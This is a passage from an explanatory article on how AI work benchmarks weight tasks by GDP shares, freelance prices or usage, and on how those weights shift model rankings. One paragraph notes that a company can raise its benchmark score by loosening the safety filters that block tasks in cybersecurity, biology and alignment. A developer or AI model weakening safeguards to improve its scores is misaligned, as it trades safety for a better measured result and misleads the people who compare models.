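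Pass-or-fail grading also hides progress. A model could go from meeting a tenth of a legal task's requirements to meeting nine tenths without changing its GDPx score. Partial credit can overstate how useful the work is, since a financial model with one serious error may be worthless to a client. How a test awards credit can matter more than the weight of its field. In finance, the best models score around 70 percent on the Vals tests, meet 58 percent of DeepFinance's criteria, and scored close to zero on GDPx's tasks at launch.

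Safety classifiers, which block a model from answering requests that look dangerous, also lower some scores. They sometimes interfere with the tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, which together carry 27 percent of the weight. A model that could solve 22 percent of the tasks in every field would score 16 instead of 22 if its classifiers blocked all the tasks in those three.

Kan and colleagues therefore also publish a ranking without the three fields, to which they added partial credit for finance and law in late November. They think either ranking could be called the correct one. Refusals should count for someone buying a model for security work, who cares about what it will do, but someone measuring ability would want to leave them out.

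The filters seriously complicate measuring gains, because a company can raise its score by loosening them. Kan and colleagues found that GPT-6.2 Astra had weaker filters than GPT-6 Astra, but also that the newer model itself refused some tasks that the old filters would have blocked. Together, these differences could have raised or lowered its score, and it is unclear how much of the doubling reflects greater ability.

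### The case for GDP shares

Weighting by GDP shares allows for AI affecting some sectors more than others, because a sector where AI is useless will get a low score and add little to the total. Suppose AI can do half the work in a sector that produces 1 percent of GDP, and a twentieth of the work in one that produces 20 percent. The first sector adds 0.5 points to the total and the second adds 1 point, so the larger sector matters more for the economy even though AI's abilities are concentrated in the smaller one. A benchmark that covered only the smaller sector would miss two thirds of the effect.

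AI revenue may be low in government or real estate partly because today's models do that work badly. If a new model did it well, a benchmark limited to the fields that bring in the most AI revenue now would show no gain. Another advantage of GDP shares is that statisticians calculate them without any stake in which model wins, whereas SemiAnalysis has to predict where revenue will appear.

This defence suits an index that covers most of the economy, but the Vals Index covers only four sectors, which make up 15.3 percent of GDP. It would also miss a breakthrough in government or real estate. Vals AI chose which sectors to include, and GDP determines how much each one counts.

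SemiAnalysis's approach is better suited to a different purpose, such as helping an engineering firm decide whether to pay for the newest model. The firm learns more from hard hardware-design tasks than from an average that includes tax research. Kan and colleagues' recommendation is meant for people tracking frontier models, and it is reasonable for them. It becomes a mistake only if someone treats a GDPx score as a measure of AI's effect on the economy.

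Vals AI licenses a private set of Finance Agent questions, and SemiAnalysis sells subscriptions to the newsletter in which it presents GDPx. The companies' own pages are the best source for their methods and scores, but either company's claim to have picked the work that matters most warrants more caution from buyers.

### Why the two rankings disagree

The benchmarks' results in late November differ enough to suggest that the weights are doing a lot of work.

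| Model | Vals Index | GDPx |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 70.1 (1st) | 16.4 (2nd) |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 69.2 (3rd) | 10.1 (6th) |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 68.8 (4th) | 10.9 (5th) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 66.4 (8th) | 19.3 (1st) |

No set of sector weights would put GPT-6.2 Astra first on the Vals Index. Claude Sonnet 5.5 beats it in finance, coding and tax, and trails it in law by only 0.3 points, so Astra could pass Sonnet only if law had about 90% of the weight. Neon would then be ahead of both, because it scores 8 points higher than Astra in law.

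The disagreement about first place must therefore come from something other than the weights on those four sectors. GDPx covers fields that the Vals Index doesn't test, its tasks are much harder, and its grading is stricter on some of them. Without different tests, dropping GDP shares would not make the Vals Index match GDPx at the top.

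## The Remote Labor Index and prices paid for freelance projects

GDP shares measure whole sectors, and the dollar values in GDPval are estimates from median wages. Freelance prices are more direct evidence of what a piece of work is worth, because a client has agreed to a price for that particular job. Two benchmarks use these prices. SWE-Lancer, which OpenAI released in February 2025, covers software jobs. The Remote Labor Index, released in October 2025, covers many more kinds of work.

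SWE-Lancer, by Miserendino, Wang and colleagues, contains more than 1,400 jobs that the software company Expensify had posted on Upwork, a freelance marketplace. They range from $50 bug fixes to a $32,000 feature, and the payments add up to $1 million. A model earns the full payment if its code passes tests or, on management tasks, if it picks the same proposal as the original manager. The best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, earned about $400,000. Scoring in dollars gives the $32,000 feature as much weight as 640 of the smallest bug fixes, whereas a plain pass rate would weight all jobs equally.

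### Collecting and filtering the projects

The Remote Labor Index comes from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes 240 projects in 23 fields, which took professionals more than 6,000 hours and cost $143,991 in total. The median price was $200, but the mean was $633 because a few projects cost far more, up to $22,500. Each project includes a brief, any input files and the professional's finished work. One brief asks for a 3D model of some earbuds and five short animations showing their features.

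To find projects, the team advertised on Upwork category by category and recruited 358 experienced freelancers, who sold samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. The freelancers supplied 550 projects, of which the team kept 207 and removed the rest as incomplete or unsuitable. The other projects in the final set were custom commissions or work the team found elsewhere online.

The Remote Labor Index excluded 18 of Upwork's 64 categories at the start. Projects had to be work that one person could do remotely without talking to the client, and that a reviewer could assess on the spot. Customer service and project management failed the first requirement, and search-engine marketing failed the second because its results take time to appear. Most legal work was too private to use.

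The index leans towards design and multimedia mainly because another rule requires that reviewers can see or hear the result in a web viewer, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), Epoch AI's comparison of work benchmarks. The rule suits videos, floor plans and music, but it excludes desktop applications and website back ends, and so much ordinary programming.

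The team also left out content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of those projects. Leaving out work that AI does well makes the score too low as a measure of how much freelance work AI can do, a problem that also applies to the saturated tests Vals AI dropped. Suppose an AI completes 16 percent of the current projects and would complete 80 percent of writing projects. If writing made up a tenth of the index, the score would be 22.4 percent instead of 16.

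Mazeika and colleagues call the index's projects a highly representative sample of remote knowledge work. But their estimate of Upwork's mix of work counts each of the 64 categories once, regardless of how many jobs it contains, and they acknowledge that the jobs skew more towards software. The number of projects in each field therefore reflects what the team could collect and display, rather than how many jobs clients post or how much they spend.

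### Counting projects and counting dollars

Three evaluators compare the AI's files with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good. Evaluators agreed 94.4 percent of the time, but agreement would be high even by chance because almost all the work fails. Two people who each passed 2.5 percent of the work at random would agree 95 percent of the time. The team's recheck of every pass is a better safeguard. The team also found no wrongly failed work in a sample of 50 projects.

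The headline score is the automation rate, the share of projects on which the AI's work passes. If xᵢ is 1 when the AI completes project i and 0 when it doesn't, pᵢ is the project's price and N is the number of projects, then

automation rate = Σ xᵢ / N

share of value = Σ pᵢxᵢ / Σ pᵢ

The first formula gives every project a capability weight of 1/240. In the second, a project's weight is its share of the total price. Mazeika and colleagues report the top half of the second fraction as "dollars earned". The two measures are related:

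share of value = automation rate × (mean price of completed projects / mean price of all projects)

If an AI completes 16 percent of the projects, and clients paid an average of $200 for those projects but $600 across the whole set, the AI has done 5.3 percent of the work by value (0.16 × 200 / 600).

The table gives both measures for the systems in the original paper. The project counts and the last column are calculated from the published figures.

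| System | Automation rate | Projects completed | Dollars earned | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | 6 | $1,720 | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | 5 | $1,280 | 0.9% |
| Grok 4 | 2.1% | 5 | $858 | 0.6% |
| GPT-5, command line | 1.7% | 4 | $1,180 | 0.8% |
| ChatGPT agent | 1.3% | 3 | $520 | 0.4% |
| GPT-5, desktop control | 0.8% | 2 | $858 | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8% | 2 | $210 | 0.1% |

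Grok 4 completed five projects and GPT-5 with desktop control completed two, but each earned $858. Every system completed a smaller share of the projects by value than by number. The successful projects were mostly work such as sound effects, logos, advertisements, short reports and interactive charts.

The counts are too small to show that AI could do only the cheap work. Half of the projects cost $200 or less, so an AI that completed a few at random would usually earn less than its automation rate suggests. The dollar measure also depends heavily on a few projects. An AI that completed only the $22,500 project would earn 15.6 percent of the total value with an automation rate of 0.4 percent. About 5 percent of the projects have no known price, so completing one of them adds no dollars.

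### The fall in the cost of the whole bundle

Mazeika and colleagues also calculate what they call autoflation, the percentage by which AI cuts the cost of buying all the projects:

autoflation = 1 − Σ min(pᵢ, cᵢ) / Σ pᵢ

Here cᵢ is the lowest cost at which any tested AI system completed project i. If none did, the client pays the professional's price. Unlike dollars earned, this measure combines the systems' results and subtracts the cost of running them.

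In the 2025 tests, an attempt cost only $2.34 on average. Autoflation across the setups in the table must therefore have been at least about 1 percent from the projects Manus completed alone, and at most 4.6 percent even if no two systems completed the same project.

The public leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, reports a similar measure, "cost savings," with different weights. It averages the percentage saved on each project, so every project again counts equally. If AI completes a $100 job for $10 and fails a $900 job, the client saves 90 percent on the first and nothing on the second, so the average saving is 45 percent. Autoflation is only 9 percent, because the client still pays $910 of the original $1,000.

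### From 2.5 to 41.3 percent

Manus set the first record at 2.5 percent. Claude Opus 4.5 later reached 3.75 percent, and Opus 4.6 reached 4.17 percent. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5, 8.3 percent for Opus 4.8 and 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5.

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gave Fable's score as 16.1 percent, as did other early reports. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that evaluators had judged only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. That score means 35 successes out of 218. If Fable had failed all the remaining projects, its score would have been 14.6 percent. The later figure of 15.8 percent matches 38 successes out of 240, so it probably comes from the completed run, with three more successes among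 the last 22 projects. That would fit the Center's statement, reported in 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), that the missing projects were spread evenly across fields and difficulty levels.

Some of the rise in scores since 2025 comes from giving the AI systems more time and better tools. The first systems had an hour per project and little of the relevant software. By July they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI agent that criticised drafts and sent them back for revision. Brand and Burnham report that Opus 4.5 already had the longer time limits and additional software but still scored only about 4 percent, so those two changes can't explain most of the later gains. Fable and Opus 4.8 had the same tools, which makes Fable's lead better evidence of a stronger model. But Fable also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others, because it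 costs more to run.

Autoflation leaves out the cost of failed attempts, which becomes large at those budgets. A client who spent $100 on each attempt and succeeded 15.8 percent of the time would pay about $633 per acceptable result, which is also the average price of a project in the index. The client would save money only by predicting which projects the AI could do or by choosing more expensive ones. Someone would also have to check the work, and the Center found that AI could not yet do this reliably. Its automated judge ranked the models well but passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's work, nearly three times the share that human evaluators passed.

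The July results include no dollar totals, so Fable's share of the work's dollar value is unknown. The illustrative 5.3 percent may understate it. The Center found that success rates were flat or slightly higher for projects that took professionals longer, and longer projects tend to cost more. If success rates were also roughly level across prices, Fable's share of the value would be close to its automation rate.

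Scores have since risen sharply. Citing Anthropic's comparisons, Hinchcliffe (2026) reports in *The Looming Labor Cliff* that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 percent in November, with Opus 5.5 at about 21.3 and GPT-6 Astra at 20.8. These scores correspond to 99, 51 and 50 completed projects. The best score has risen from 6 projects to 99 in about a year, doubling roughly every three months. It can double only once more before it nears 100 percent, and even a perfect score would not cover the kinds of freelance work that the index omits.

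### What a freelance price measures

Price only partly reflects difficulty. Among the index's projects, price and working time have a correlation of 0.785 on logarithmic scales, so differences in hours account for about 62 percent of the variation in price. The most expensive of the ten public projects, a set of interior designs, took 22 hours, while the cheaper earbuds project took 60.

Scarcity and bargaining power also affect prices. A freelancer with a rare skill and a full calendar can hold out for more, while a newcomer may accept very little to get a first review. Prices also depend on the client's budget. A bank may pay $2,000 for a logo and a local band $50, even if the designer puts the same effort into both. Weighting by price would then count the bank's logo 40 times as much, although an AI that could draw one could probably draw the other.

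Location can have a similar effect, because freelancers in countries with very different living costs compete for the same jobs. The freelancers who supplied samples had earned an average of $23,364 on Upwork over 2,341 hours, or about $10 an hour. That is less than a third of the mean US wage, perhaps because many of them live where pay is lower. The index's projects work out at about $22 an hour, perhaps because freelancers submitted their better-paid work or misremembered the prices and times they reported. Some prices are also a professional's estimate of what it would cost to redo the work, rather than sale prices.

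The Remote Labor Index credits an AI with a project's full price for producing the files alone. Even when that price comes from a genuine sale, the client may also have been paying for advice, revisions and someone to call if the work went wrong.

Prices still have an advantage over GDPval's method of multiplying wages by hours, because they reflect what someone would pay for the result. A designer who takes twice as long as a rival can't usually charge twice as much for the same logo. A client deciding what to hand over to AI needs to know what a freelancer would charge, regardless of how much skill or bargaining contributed to the price.

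AI is also changing freelance prices. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Siddiq and Zhang of 2.26 million Upwork contracts from 2021 to early 2026. After ChatGPT appeared, demand in the fields most exposed to language models fell by about 7 percent and shifted towards cheaper freelancers. Hourly rates became better predictors of who got hired, while credentials, work history and ratings became worse ones. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) reports that Upwork's contracts for generative AI and creative work rose by 90 percent in the year to early 2026, while average pay per contract fell by 13 percent, which could happen without the work becoming any easier.

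Clients may also be asking for more work in each contract. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. The price per project can therefore rise even if each part of the work has become cheaper.

The Remote Labor Index avoids these shifts by keeping its original prices without adjusting them for inflation. Most of the prices date from the past five years. Like Davidson's fixed 2020 weights, the fixed prices keep a skill from losing importance just because AI has made it cheap.

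## Weighting by what people use AI assistants for

Wage bills and freelance prices leave out unpaid work, but AI companies' usage records include it. Requests to explain a blood test are recorded in the same way as requests to repair a program, so researchers can count both and turn the counts into weights. The counts reflect what people want from AI, but mostly for tasks it already does well enough to be worth asking for.

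### From a conversation to a weight

A language model first assigns each conversation to the O*NET task it most resembles. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (Somerstep, Guha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model works down a tree of categories, from broad kinds of work to single tasks. Each task's share of conversations then serves as its weight in the index.

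In November 2025, Anthropic found that fixing software errors made up 6 percent of conversations on Claude.ai, its consumer product. A 10-point improvement on that task alone would therefore have added 0.6 points to a score weighted by share of conversations.

Outsiders can't check such shares directly, because the conversations are private. Somerstep and colleagues rebuilt the method with WildChat, a public collection of 3.2 million exchanges with ChatGPT models. They kept the 1.67 million unique chats in English, and a language model judged 47.2 percent of those relevant to work. For each relevant chat, a model summarised the request, a search found the three O*NET tasks closest in meaning, and another model discarded poor matches. A chat can count towards several occupations. For example, one that matches two of an editor's tasks and one of a lawyer's counts two thirds towards editors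 and one third towards lawyers.

Like Anthropic's index, the open index shows heavy use for programming and little for legal work. But it gives the most weight to the arts, whereas Anthropic's gives the most to computing. It also gives a surprisingly large share to protective services, the job family of police and firefighters, because O*NET lists some translation work there and people often ask chatbots to translate. A benchmark designer who relied on that weight would write too many tests about policing.

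The labels also describe the request, not the person who made it. Managers made up 23 percent of respondents to a recent Anthropic survey of Claude users, but management tasks account for only 4 percent of sessions. Many of those managers presumably use Claude to draft documents or write code, so their conversations count towards other occupations.

### What people ask Claude for

That survey appears in Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), the newest edition of the company's main study of Claude use. The most common outputs of Claude's chat product and its office agent, Cowork, are explanations (17 percent of conversations), documents and reports (15 percent) and guidance (11 percent). Code and other technical work make up about a sixth. Tasks from computing occupations account for about 30 percent of Claude usage, far above those occupations' share of US jobs.

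Businesses that build Claude into their own software through its application programming interface (API) use it for a narrower range of work than consumers do. The earlier editions allow a direct comparison of the two groups.

| | Claude.ai, November 2025 | Claude.ai, February 2026 | API, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing tasks | 34% | 35% | 46% |
| Ten most common tasks | 24% | 19% | 32% |

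Office and administrative work made up another 13 percent of API records in November, up three points from August. Education was the second-largest category on Claude.ai, having grown from 9 percent of conversations in January 2025 to 15 percent in November. Computing had peaked at 40 percent in March 2025.

The purposes of conversations also changed quickly. Between November and February, personal use rose from 35 to 42 percent of Claude.ai conversations, and coursework fell from 19 to 12 percent. Anthropic attributes the changes partly to student holidays and an influx of casual users, who asked more about sports, product comparisons and home maintenance. Those questions also get occupational labels, so the average wage attached to a Claude.ai task fell from $49.30 to $47.90 an hour. A usage-weighted index would have changed over those three months even if nobody had released a better model.

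### ChatGPT and the part that is not work

OpenAI's economists and David Deming of Harvard did a similar study, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025). They classified 1.58 million messages, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, and found that practical guidance made up 28.3 percent of use, writing 28.1 percent and seeking information 21.3 percent. Their sample covered only consumer plans, as Invezz's *ChatGPT is now used more for personal tasks than work, study finds* (2025) points out, so the shares are little evidence of how companies with business accounts use ChatGPT.

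Work's share of ChatGPT messages fell from about 47 percent in June 2024 to 27 percent a year later, Gizmodo reports. The number of work messages would still have risen if total messages grew by more than about 74 percent over the year.

Anyone who wants weights has to choose whether to include the other 73 percent of messages, which are personal. Writing was the largest use at work, at 40 percent of work messages, but it falls to about 11 percent when personal messages are included, and the weight of every other kind of paid work shrinks by the same factor. Dropping personal messages makes the weights easier to compare with wage bills but discards most of what people use the product for. About one message in ten involves tutoring, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. Much of that tutoring is probably unpaid.

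Programming made up 4.2 percent of ChatGPT messages, while computing tasks made up about a third of conversations on Claude.ai. Computing tasks include more than programming, but the gap is far too large for that to explain. If a model gains 20 points on computing and 5 on everything else, as in the earlier example, its measured gain depends heavily on whose usage records supply the weight.

| Source of the computing weight | Weight | Gain in the index |
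|---|---|---|
| Share of US employment | 3.4% | 5.5 points |
| ChatGPT consumer messages, 2025 | 4.2% | 5.6 points |
| Claude.ai conversations, November 2025 | 34% | 10.1 points |
| Claude API records, November 2025 | 46% | 11.9 points |

By coincidence, ChatGPT's consumers give computing nearly the same weight as the US labour market does.

OpenAI now publishes usage data in regular releases. *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) includes figures for September 2026, among them the share of each kind of message that comes from users with typically masculine or feminine names. These releases are a better starting point for new weights than the older study, because the work share in that study changed by 20 points in a single year.

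### How capability feeds back into the weights

People stop asking an assistant for help with tasks it does badly. Those tasks then get little weight, so the assistant's weakness at them has little effect on its usage-weighted score. If a chatbot makes errors in accounts, for example, bookkeeping's share of usage may fall, even though the errors don't reduce the wage bill for bookkeeping.

In a hypothetical case, an assistant has two skills, coding and bookkeeping. A new version is much better at coding but hardly better at bookkeeping, so programmers use it more and bookkeeping becomes a smaller share of total use.

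| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Coding score | 60 | 80 |
| Bookkeeping score | 20 | 22 |
| Coding's usage share | 75% | 90% |
| Bookkeeping's usage share | 25% | 10% |
| **Usage-weighted score** | **50** | **74.2** |

The index rises by 24.2 points, which is more than either skill gained. With the old weights the gain would have been 15.5 points. The other 8.7 come from the shift in use towards the skill that already had the higher score. In general,

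change in index = Σ (old weight × change in score) + Σ (change in weight × new score)

and only the first sum measures better performance.

The second sum can also be negative. Suppose that the new version had instead raised bookkeeping from 20 to 45 and coding from 60 to 62, and that this attracted so many bookkeepers that they now account for 75 percent of use. The index would fall from 50 to 49.25, although the assistant had improved at both skills. So weights that follow usage overstate progress when improvements go to skills that are already strong, and understate it when a weak skill becomes good enough to attract users.

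Fixing the weights at their starting values prevents both distortions, but those values reflect what AI could do at the time. Bookkeeping may have had only 25 percent of the use because the assistant was bad at it. If people would have used both skills equally often had the assistant been equally good at them, weights of one half each would better reflect demand, and the gain in the first case would be 11 points. The records don't include how much people would have used each skill in that case.

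Evidence from Claude fits this account. Wan and colleagues used simulations to estimate how much time AI could save on each task, then compared the estimates with Claude usage. They predicted a saving of at least 25 percent for 73 percent of the tasks with noticeable Claude use, but their figures imply a saving that large for only about 40 percent of all tasks. Claude also succeeds less often on tasks that would take a person longer, according to Anthropic's January report. If users learn this and do their longest tasks themselves, usage records will underweight the work on which AI has the most room to improve.

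Use may also influence skill, because a company has good commercial reasons to improve what its customers already use most. A correlation between use and skill can't show which came first.

### OpenAI's correlation of 0.34

A more direct test compares usage before and after a new model's release. In OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), Elliott Mokski and Suproteem Sarkar studied customers on ChatGPT's two business plans around the releases of GPT-5.5 in April, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 in September. For each department, they compared GPT-5.6's improvement on GDPval with growth in the use of frontier models (OpenAI's large reasoning models). The correlation across 19 departments was 0.34, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026).

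A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and its square gives the share of variation that a straight line accounts for, which here is about 12 percent. The other 88 percent comes from other differences between departments, such as their software and their managers' enthusiasm, and from chance.

A correlation of 0.34 across only 19 departments doesn't establish even the direction of the link. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.69, so the true relationship could be slightly negative or strongly positive. If there were no link, a correlation at least this far from zero would still occur about 15 percent of the time. The same correlation across 34 departments would just pass the usual test of statistical significance. Even millions of messages per department wouldn't help much, because the calculation compares departments. Noise in the GDPval gains tends to weaken a measured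 correlation, so the true link could be stronger than 0.34.

The growth measure is proportional, so a department that goes from 2 to 4 percent frontier use counts as growing more than one that goes from 40 to 60 percent. Departments that had barely tried the models could therefore have a large effect on the result.

Mokski and Sarkar say that benchmarks may help to forecast usage but don't account for all the factors behind it. Their result bears on usage weights only indirectly, because it concerns which model people choose, while the weights depend on which tasks they bring. Between April 20 and November 22, frontier requests per active user grew 3.5 times and all requests 1.4 times, so much of the change came from people moving to stronger models. A sales team could make that switch and keep asking for the same things, in which case its task weights would not change.

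For usage weights, a better test would track individual tasks. Researchers could measure how much a new model improved on each of a few hundred O*NET tasks, then check whether the tasks on which it improved gained usage share over the following months relative to those on which it did not. Anthropic and OpenAI both have the records to do this.

### Users, products and prices

Usage shares also change when the mix of users changes. On Claude.ai, people who had signed up a year before the February sample devoted 38 percent of their conversations to personal matters, compared with 44 percent for the newest users. The share of coursework is highest in the poorest countries, and the share of personal use is highest in the richest. When a provider expands quickly in schools, its usage weights will shift towards education even if its existing customers' needs stay the same.

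Anthropic found that people who had used Claude for at least six months had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. Among people doing the same narrow task, the difference was about 3 points. The longer-term users may have learned how to get better answers, or people who got poor answers may have stopped using Claude. In either case, the records overrepresent people for whom Claude works.

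Even within one profession, usage weights depend on which product is measured. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) describes a November study of how scientists use Claude. Data analysis made up 33.7 percent of their Claude sessions and 48.1 percent of sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, but only an estimated 27.6 percent of their working time. An index of research ability with weights from Claude Code would be nearly half data analysis, even though the scientists surveyed considered generating ideas and gathering data more important to their results.

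Pricing affects what people ask. A subscriber pays nothing extra to request one more recipe, at least until reaching a usage limit, while a business on the API pays for every request. API records therefore come closer to showing what people will pay for. API customers also match the model to the task more closely. For every extra $10 in the hourly wage associated with a task, the share of requests that go to Opus, one of Anthropic's more expensive model lines, rises by 2.8 percentage points on the API and 1.5 points on Claude.ai.

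### Conversations, tokens or hours saved

The unit of counting can matter as much as the choice of users. The median conversation that produces a blog post has 13 rounds of back-and-forth in Claude's chat product or Cowork, but the median Claude Code session that produces one has a single human prompt. Counting messages would give the chat or Cowork post 13 times the weight of the Claude Code post. Counting API calls has nearly the opposite effect, because Claude Code splits one programming job into many small calls and the classifier labels each as a separate task.

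Another option is to weight by tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes. In work conversations, a typical explanation takes about a fifth as many tokens as the median conversation, and building an app takes more than three times as many. The next table uses those ratios for ten explanations and one app. The time savings are invented figures of six minutes for each explanation and nine hours for the app.

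| What to count | Weight of ten explanations | Weight of one app |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 91% | 9% |
| Tokens | 40% | 60% |
| Hours saved | 10% | 90% |

Token use may partly track economic value. Conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations use about twice as many tokens as those about tasks from the worst-paid third. But the relationship is loose. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, yet conversations about pharmacists' tasks use about a twentieth as many tokens. A pharmacist's question about a drug interaction may need only a short answer.

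Token counts also depend on how a model works. Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps, so a task can gain weight because the latest model uses more tokens on it. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) shows how far this can distort a statistic. With the methods that official agencies apply to software, the price of running AI models fell by about 10 percent a year. After adjusting for model quality, it fell by about half. But the price per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models increased the number of tokens faster than the price per token fell. Weights based on spending would have the same problem. A customer whose bill for contract reviews doubles may be getting twice as many reviews, or the same number from a model that uses more tokens.

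Hours saved come closest to economic value, and Anthropic's productivity estimate based on Claude conversations relies on them. But they are seriously flawed as capability weights because they already depend on capability. A task on which AI saves no time gets a weight of zero, however much people want help with it. Multiplying the weight by a test score therefore counts the same strength twice.

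### EconEvals and the tasks that usage misses

To get around the gaps in usage, Wan and colleagues released EconEvals in July 2026, a set of tests made from real requests where possible and invented ones elsewhere. They started with 4,499,105 public conversations. About 3.2 million came from WildChat, a million from LMSYS-Chat-1M, and the rest from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers.

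They wanted at least 50 good requests for each of O*NET's 2,087 detailed work activities. Each activity, such as "Develop instructional materials", groups similar tasks from different jobs. Checking every conversation against every activity would have required more than nine billion comparisons, so they picked the 200 activities that looked most promising, retrieved the 300 most similar conversations for each related task, and passed these through six rounds of classification. The later rounds used a more expensive model. They also removed homework, jokes and requests that no text-only model could answer.

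This left 143 activities, or 6.9 percent, with enough requests. Wan and colleagues checked a sample of 50 and agreed with 91 percent of the labels. Much of the shortfall reflects the cost of searching. They estimate that a search costing 300 times as much would have found enough requests for about 806 activities. The remaining 1,281, or 61 percent of the total, would still have had too few for any reweighting of public chats to measure how well AI does them.

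The 143 activities cover 31 percent of the Claude usage that Wan and colleagues could match to O*NET. They leave out Claude's two most frequent activities, modifying software to improve its performance and tutoring students who need extra help. Public chats are biased towards casual use, according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). Many are also conversations with much weaker models, such as GPT-3.5, so they reflect what people thought was worth asking those models.

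For the other activities, Wan and colleagues had GPT-5-mini play a worker with a particular employer, job title and level of experience. An interviewer asked the worker for a prompt that saved 90 to 100 percent of the time on a task. A stronger model checked whether someone in that job would really do this and whether the prompt contained enough information to answer. Each time a prompt failed, the interviewer asked for one that saved less time. This produced requests for all 2,087 activities at a small fraction of the cost of hiring professionals to write them.

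A language model then judged the answers of ten AI models against those of a reference model, OpenAI's o3-mini. On 500 raw requests drawn at random from the public data, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b tied for first place. On 50 requests from each of the 143 activities, with the activities weighted equally, it won by a clear margin. The ranking was otherwise similar to the one on the raw requests, but the scores were further apart. gpt-oss-120b also came first in 35 of the 37 activities that had a statistically clear winner.

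The economic weighting may separate the models better, as Wan and colleagues claim, but the two sets of requests also differ in content and size. The second set excludes homework, jokes and unanswerable requests, on which models may differ least. It also contains 7,150 requests instead of 500, which makes it easier to tell a narrow lead from a tie. The filtering could explain why the scores spread out, but the sample size can't. Scoring the same filtered requests twice, once in proportion to use and once with each activity weighted equally, would isolate the effect of the weights.

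The synthetic requests give some reassurance about the activities that usage misses. Wan and colleagues tested 20 of the 143 activities and 20 of the rest, and model rankings were similar across the two groups, with an average rank correlation of 0.86. For the 20 activities with both kinds of request, the correlation between real and synthetic rankings was only 0.67, so some of that agreement may come from the uniform style of the invented prompts. The gaps between models were largest on activities that involve advising people and mostly very small on record-keeping, so the weights still affect the size of a measured difference.

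Wan and colleagues predicted time savings of at least a quarter on 7,159 tasks. Of these, 5,681 (79 percent) had little or no recorded Claude use, including online merchants calculating revenue and expenses and architects administering construction contracts. When the simulations predicted little saving, the most common obstacle was physical work, but privacy rules and company software that a chatbot can't access also limited the savings on many tasks.

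The gap between capability and use is probably large, but 79 percent is a loose estimate of its size. "Little or no use" means less than 0.0025 percent of Claude.ai's work traffic, or one conversation in 40,000. If people spread their conversations evenly over all of O*NET's 18,796 tasks, each would get about 0.0053 percent, so a task with nearly half that share would still fall below the threshold. The threshold also doesn't account for how many people do each task. A task done by only a few hundred specialists could fall below it even if all of them used Claude every day. Some workers may instead use ChatGPT or AI built into their accounting software. The predicted savings are also based on a language model's account of a worker's day.

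Somerstep and colleagues found a gap in the same direction for nine occupations. They gave Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, almost 5,000 simulated workplace requests that required software tools. It made about 60 percent of the required tool calls correctly and scored 4.08 out of 5 for following the intended workflow. The share of requests it completed was higher than the share whose tasks appeared regularly in the WildChat records. Those records come from older ChatGPT models, so progress since people wrote the messages may explain some of the gap.

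### What usage shows that wages miss

Despite these problems, usage is the only weighting that lets the people using AI decide what counts. Officials decide how to classify occupations, and Vals AI and SemiAnalysis picked their sectors. Under usage weighting, questions about sleep, which peak on Claude at 5 a.m., count because users thought they mattered enough to ask.

The strongest argument for weighting by usage is that it counts unpaid uses, which weighting by wages sets at zero. An assistant that gets better at helping a parent with a school form, or a patient with a diagnosis, has become more useful. The ChatGPT study, as quoted by DESIblitz, argues that the rapid growth of non-work use "suggests that the welfare gains from generative AI usage could be substantial". A count of messages doesn't measure how large those gains are, because it gives a request for a limerick the same weight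 as a question about chest pain.

Usage data also update quickly. Anthropic now samples conversations every hour. On April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Official wage data come out once a year and would take far longer to show a new kind of work. But this sensitivity also makes short samples risky. Personal use of Claude's chat and Cowork products rises from around 35 percent of conversations on weekdays to just under 50 percent at weekends, so sampling a few days earlier or later could look like a change in demand. Averaging over a full year would smooth out the effects of weekends, tax season and school holidays.

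Failed requests may be the most useful part of the usage records for deciding what AI should get better at. If thousands of people keep asking an assistant to reconcile their accounts and most of them get wrong answers, there is demand for a skill the assistant lacks. Anthropic already estimates whether each conversation succeeded, so it could list the tasks with many attempts and few successes. The list would miss people who gave up or never tried, but it would give weak skills more weight than weighting by hours saved does.

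## Whose priorities the weights encode

Weighting by usage reflects the priorities of people who use AI assistants, while weighting by wages reflects those of whoever pays for work. Statisticians who measure inflation have faced a similar choice since at least the 1950s. Their terms for it also apply to AI, because an ordinary price index and a wage-weighted index of AI progress both assign weight by dollars rather than by people.

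### Counting dollars or counting people

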